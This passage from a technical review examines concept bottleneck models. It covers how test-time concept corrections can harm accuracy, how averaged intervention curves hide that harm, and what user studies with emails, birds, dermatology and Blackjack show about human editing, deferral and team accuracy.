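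L_mono had an advantage in this test because it trains on random orders and the test also used random orders. The researchers acknowledge that a user or a selection policy would choose concepts differently.

The car example can't explain the harm in these models, because their f is linear and a linear function can't compute whether two values differ. Verghese and colleagues suggest that corrections produce combinations of concept values and side-channel values that f did not meet in training. A single concept value outside its training range may be enough to cause harm. An uncertain encoder keeps its predictions close to the average, so its predictions for a rare feature might range only from 0.1 to 0.4. If f gives that feature a weight of 5, the feature's contribution to a species' score varies by 1.5 in training. Correcting the value from 0.1 to 1 adds 4.5, which may be enough to give a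 wrong species the highest score.

### Frequent harm can be small

These figures measure cross-entropy, not accuracy, and an order counted as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate stage rose by more than 0.00000001. An order of 50 corrections has 49 intermediate stages, so it has many chances to exceed that threshold. The 91.2% measures how often harm occurred, but gives very little indication of how much it would matter to a user.

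The harms and the benefit were both small. An endpoint harm of 0.0198 corresponds to the probability of the right species falling from 50% to 49%. A worst partial harm of 0.0054 corresponds to a fall from 50% to 49.7%, and 0.0004 to a fall of about 0.02 percentage points. The benefit after 50 corrections, −0.0019 at the endpoint, corresponds to a rise from 50% to 50.1%.

Corrections can therefore do little harm without being useful. A model that ignores its concepts has zero harm at every stage and satisfies monotonicity, because corrections never change its loss. L_mono would not penalize such a model. L_int instead rewards the model for using true values, but on these birds it left very little to gain. A paper that reports a reduction in harm should also report how much accuracy the corrections add.

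Small averages can also hide serious damage to a few photographs. The test set had 2,374 photographs. If a correction lowers the probability of the right species from 90% to 10% on one of them, the loss on that photograph rises by 2.2, but the average rises by only 0.0009. Six such photographs would be enough to produce an average harm of about 0.0054, even if the loss on the rest did not change.

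### What an average curve conceals

Most intervention curves average over random orders. In an invented example with two concepts, the loss starts at 1.0. Correcting only concept A raises it to 1.2, correcting only B lowers it to 0.6, and correcting both lowers it to 0.5.

| Order | Start | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| B, then A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
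| Average | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A user who corrects only A is worse off than one who corrects nothing, but the published curve would not show this harm because the average error falls at every step. In the brain-tumour study, the harm was visible because the average score fell below its starting value.

Tuning can add to the problem. Espinosa Zarlenga chose the weight of L_int by the area under the intervention curve on validation images. In the example above, that area would be the same if both orders had a loss of 0.9 after one correction, so selecting by area would not favor the safer model.

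Verghese and colleagues avoid this by plotting all 512 orders and marking the median, the most harmful and the least harmful. Each line is still an average over the test photographs, with the same concepts corrected for every photograph. To see harm to predictions for individual photographs, a researcher would also need to count how many labels changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right at each stage.

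## Studies with human participants and imperfect correctors

Researchers were still testing models with oracles in 2026. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a program corrected every concept that a cancer-imaging model got wrong. This raised the area under the ROC curve for diagnosis by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for masses. The paper lists the oracle's advance knowledge of the mistakes as a limitation and calls for tests in which radiologists choose what to correct.

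### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested CBMs with 705 people, who made 6,959 classifications in two online studies. In the email study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model used six concepts, such as time pressure and a request to reply. The researchers removed the senders' addresses so that participants could not use a clue the model lacked. In the bird study, 342 participants distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows using the six-concept model described in the first section. The researchers checked the concept labels by hand and chose photographs in which all the relevant parts were visible, so hidden parts should have caused few problems.

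Each participant worked with one of four levels of support: none, the model's label, the label with a read-only list of concepts, or the label with concepts they could edit. Clicking a concept switched it between "detected" and "not detected" and immediately updated the label. Everyone classified ten items without feedback. The model was right about eight of them, so a participant who accepted every label would have scored 80%.

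| Who or what decides | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 73% |
| Model alone, on the items shown | 80% | 80% |
| Person with the label | 81% | 79% |
| Person with the label and read-only concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Person with the label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Label predictor f with all the true concepts | 93% | 100% |

The last row comes from the full test sets, not the selected items.

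In the email study, all three supported groups did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another. In the bird study, both groups that saw concepts did better than the unaided group, while the label-only group did not. Neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so the main comparison doesn't establish that concepts add any benefit beyond the label alone.

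The groups that saw concepts also received more instruction. They read a definition of each concept and learned which class it indicated, while the other participants in the bird study had only three example photographs of each species. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from learning what to look for, which a printed guide could also provide.

Support helped mainly when the model was right. On birds the model classified correctly, accuracy was 74% for unaided participants, 85% with the label, 90% with read-only concepts and 89% with editable ones. On birds the model got wrong, participants with editable concepts were right 60% of the time, while the overall figures imply roughly 69% for unaided participants. The model may have misled some people, although this difference was not statistically significant. In the email study, concepts helped somewhat when the model was wrong. Participants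 with read-only concepts correctly classified 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

The email model was also more accurate than participants had reason to think, classifying 92.3% of the full test set correctly. The results imply that people with read-only concepts were right about 87% of the emails the model classified correctly. If they behaved the same way on the full test set, they would classify about 85% of emails correctly, 7 points less than if they accepted every label. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers chose many of the emails for their difficulty and people might rely more on a model that made fewer mistakes.

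### Which concepts people changed

Participants who could edit concepts made an average of 6.9 edits across ten emails and 9.6 across ten birds, out of 60 concepts in each case. They changed 22% of the wrong values in the email study and 33% in the bird study, so most of the mistakes an oracle would have corrected remained. They also changed 9% of the values that were already right in the email study and 5% in the bird study.

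Right values are more common than wrong ones, so even a low rate of needless edits can add up to many. Combined with the average number of edits, these rates imply that about four in five edits to bird concepts changed a wrong value, but only about one in three edits to email concepts did. A value counts as wrong here if it differs from the dataset's label, and language models produced the email labels. When two of the researchers labelled the study's emails, they initially agreed on only 74% of the concept values, compared with 90% for the birds. Some of the apparent mistakes in the email study may therefore have been reasonable judgements.

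Edits were associated with better decisions only in the bird study. Participants decided correctly on 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and on 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The statistical analysis allowed for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between photographs, so neither is likely to explain the whole gap for birds. But participants chose when to edit, and they probably looked more closely at the photographs whose concepts they edited, which may explain some of the gap.

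### Dropping the people who never edited

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these participants from the bird study, accuracy in the editable group rose from 83% to 86%. The difference from the label-only group's 79% was then barely significant (p = 0.049). The paper's conclusion that people must actively use a CBM to get its full benefit relies heavily on this comparison.

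The researchers dropped people for something they did after assignment, so the comparison is no longer between random groups. The label-only group still contains people who would never have edited a concept even if they could. The reported averages imply that the dropped participants scored about 77%. If they were simply less motivated, removing them would raise the editing group's average even if editing had no effect.

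Comparing everyone who had editable concepts with everyone who had read-only ones avoids this problem, because the two groups differed only in whether they could edit. In the bird study, they scored 83% and 82%. If the option made no difference to people who never used it, the whole gain of 1 point must come from the 65% who did, which gives an average benefit of

1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

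for those who edited. With samples of this size, the true benefit could easily be zero.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that more engaged people may have chosen to edit. They doubt that this fully explains the result, because dropping the non-editors from the email study brought no comparable improvement. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. Dropping non-editors raised the editable group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of the unaided group for emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for birds. The email result improved even though editing an email's concepts was not associated with classifying it correctly, which is what one would expect if the people who never edited were generally less careful.

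A future study could let all participants edit concepts in a practice round, keep only those who made edits, and then randomly assign them to groups.

The bird study also lost participants unevenly across groups. The researchers excluded 209 of 551 people, including 196 who had failed an attention check. Of those 196, 130 were in the unaided group, 38 saw only the label, 19 had read-only concepts and 9 had editable ones. The unaided participants who remained may have been unusually attentive, which would make support look less useful than it was. To fill the groups, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to specific groups instead of at random, but leaving them out did not change the results.

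### Confidence and trust

Support had no significant effect on confidence in the email study. In the bird study, confidence was significantly higher with editable concepts (median 4 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without support (median 3), and no other pair of groups differed significantly.

Participants with support also answered eight questions about their trust in the model, and their answers did not differ significantly between groups. When the researchers excluded people who had not edited any concepts, answers to one question differed in both studies. People who had edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice (medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds, on a seven-point scale). Seeing the model's mistakes may have lowered their trust, but people who already doubted the model may also have been more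 likely to edit it.

An exploratory analysis of the bird study suggests that wrong concepts can make people reject a correct label. Participants who could read but not edit the concepts seemed less likely to accept a correct label as the number of wrong concepts grew, while those who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the decline in acceptance in the read-only group was not significant on its own.

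### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller studies that included experts. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten SkinCon images with a model that was right about 70% of them. All twelve could adjust the model's 22 concepts with sliders, and seven did. They made 93 changes, of which only 14 changed the model's label.

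In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. One version of the model was 99% accurate and another was 81% accurate. Of the 52 players who could adjust concepts, 23 did, and they made 65% of their changes with the less accurate version. Only 29 of the 243 changes altered the model's suggested move.

The researchers classified 160 of the 243 changes as something other than a simple correction, because the player had moved a slider to an intermediate value or changed the same concept more than once. Some players were probably exploring how the model worked. Simulations with an oracle can't test whether this exploration helps, because an oracle never explores.

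Bogani and colleagues found that concepts and interventions brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly raise accuracy, and that people sometimes trusted the model when they should not have. With only 13 players in each Blackjack group, the study could have missed a substantial improvement. The researchers point out that all the dermatologists could edit concepts, so there was no comparison group to show what difference editing made.

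### Answers that are uncertain

People who can't tell whether a bird has a striped chest might prefer to answer "probably". Collins and colleagues studied such answers in 2023, first in a simulated task where the model added handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits. They added a controlled amount of uncertainty to the concept labels. For CBMs and CEMs trained on definite values, even slightly uncertain corrections were much less effective. Training on uncertain values helped, but too much uncertainty in training lowered accuracy.

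Using the answers about the bird photographs required choosing a number for "probably", and the choice sometimes changed accuracy greatly. Suppose "striped chest" has a weight of 2.0 in f. If "probably" means 0.6, the answer adds 1.2 to the score, but if it means 0.9, it adds 1.8. The predicted label may therefore differ even though the person made the same judgement.

For CUB-S, their relabelled set of bird photographs, participants gave percentages instead. Most people's percentages matched their accuracy fairly well, though a few were far off, and the match was partly due to people correctly giving 0% to many rare options, such as purple. On average, participants gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, perhaps because selecting only one or two options was easier. A system could learn to adjust for this consistent bias. However, the researchers judged the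 answers against species averages, so someone who accurately described an unusual bird would have seemed badly calibrated.

### Answers that are wrong

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the effect of mistakes in the training labels. They randomly reversed a fixed share of CUB's concept labels and changed the same share of species labels. An oracle then corrected every concept at test time.

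| Training labels changed | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction | Intervention gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 25 points |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 45 points |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 49 points |

The intervention gain rose as the models got worse. At 40% noise, the model was less accurate with every concept corrected than the clean model was without intervention. Correcting the concept values cannot fix f, which had learned to give too little weight to some informative concepts and too much to irrelevant ones.

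Park and colleagues also supplied deliberately wrong corrections. A few wrong values reduced accuracy only slightly in models trained on clean labels, but much more in models trained on noisy labels. They chose which concepts to get wrong at random, whereas people are more likely to make mistakes on similar colours or parts they can't see clearly. If a selection policy also tends to select those concepts, tests with random errors may underestimate how much human errors reduce accuracy.

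### Deciding when to ask a person

Chauhan and colleagues varied the cost of a question but not the reliability of the answer. Besides their expert-based costs for chest x-rays, they tried random costs from 1 to 7 for the concepts in the bird and knee data. The policy again did better when its score included the costs. Every answer was the dataset's label, and they ran no experiments with people. For the chest x-rays, they recorded uncertain findings as absent, so the program could answer a definite "no" where the radiologist's report was uncertain. In practice, difficult concepts are likely to cost more to ask about and to be answered less reliably, so some of these questions would bring little benefit for their cost.

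Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model to decide for itself when to hand a question to a person. For each concept, the model can answer "present", "absent" or "defer", and it can also defer the final label. A wrong answer costs 1, whether it comes from the model or the person, and each deferral adds a fixed cost λ. The best choice is therefore to defer when

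P(person is wrong) + λ < P(model is wrong)

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a concept, the person has a 20% chance, and deferring to the person adds a penalty λ. With λ = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.25 if the model defers and 0.30 if it doesn't, so it should defer. With λ = 0.15, the expected loss from deferring rises to 0.35, so the model should use its own prediction. The training data must include the person's answers so that the model can learn where that person is reliable.

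A rule like this could have helped with the LLM corrector that Skirzyński and colleagues tested on robots, because the rule could have learned not to query the LLM about knees. But the loss counts every concept error equally, so the model may query a concept that hardly affects the label.

Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small everyday images, using 16 concepts that could not distinguish some classes from each other, such as deer and cats. The class labels came from real people, but the answers about concepts were simulated and always correct. With no penalty for deferring, the full model reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for a version that could defer the class but not the concepts.

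The CUB experiment simulated fallible concept answers from the workers' recorded uncertainty, but assumed the simulated person always knew the species. When the penalty for deferring, λ, was low, the model deferred nearly every species decision and accuracy approached 100%. At λ = 0.10, the model named the species itself for about 75% of photographs, and at λ = 0.50 for 89%. At these higher penalties, allowing the model to defer concepts did not clearly improve accuracy.

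Pugnana and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the human answers, but the choice of labels may also have contributed. They used the standard 112 majority-voted concepts, so a worker who correctly reports what one photograph shows can be marked wrong, and the model learns not to request human answers.

*DeCoDe* (2025), which also uses concepts to decide when to involve a person, criticises the common assumption that handing a case to a human is always safe. People differ in expertise and in how well they know the task, so a fixed rule for deferring can lower accuracy.

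### Model accuracy and team accuracy

In a simulation, researchers score the model's label after the corrections. In a user study, they usually score the person's final decision. When there are only two classes, the accuracy of the person and model together is

team accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·w

where a is the model's accuracy before any edits, r is the share of its right labels that match the person's final answer, and w is the share of its wrong labels that the person rejects. For participants with editable concepts in the bird study, this gives 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.83.

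The same bird model's f is 100% accurate when it receives every true concept. This is compatible with the 83% result because the 100% measures how well f uses correct values, while the 83% also depends on whether people find the mistakes, correct them and accept the new label. Participants changed only a third of the wrong concepts, so they never tested f with every concept correct.

Team accuracy can also rise when model accuracy does not. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 100 birds. For ten of them, the user notices that the model has missed a striped chest and names the right species without editing anything. Team accuracy rises by 10 points, while the model's accuracy stays at 80%. If the user instead edits the concept for ten misclassified birds whose species they already knew, the model's accuracy rises by 10 points but team accuracy doesn't change.

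A user study can separate these cases by recording the person's answer before they see the model's output, the model's label before and after the edits, and the person's final answer. Furby and colleagues scored both the model's label after people's edits and the joint decisions. If the edits improve the model's label but not the final decision, the developer needs to find out why people reject good advice. If the edits don't improve the label, the cause is more likely to be the edits or how f uses them.
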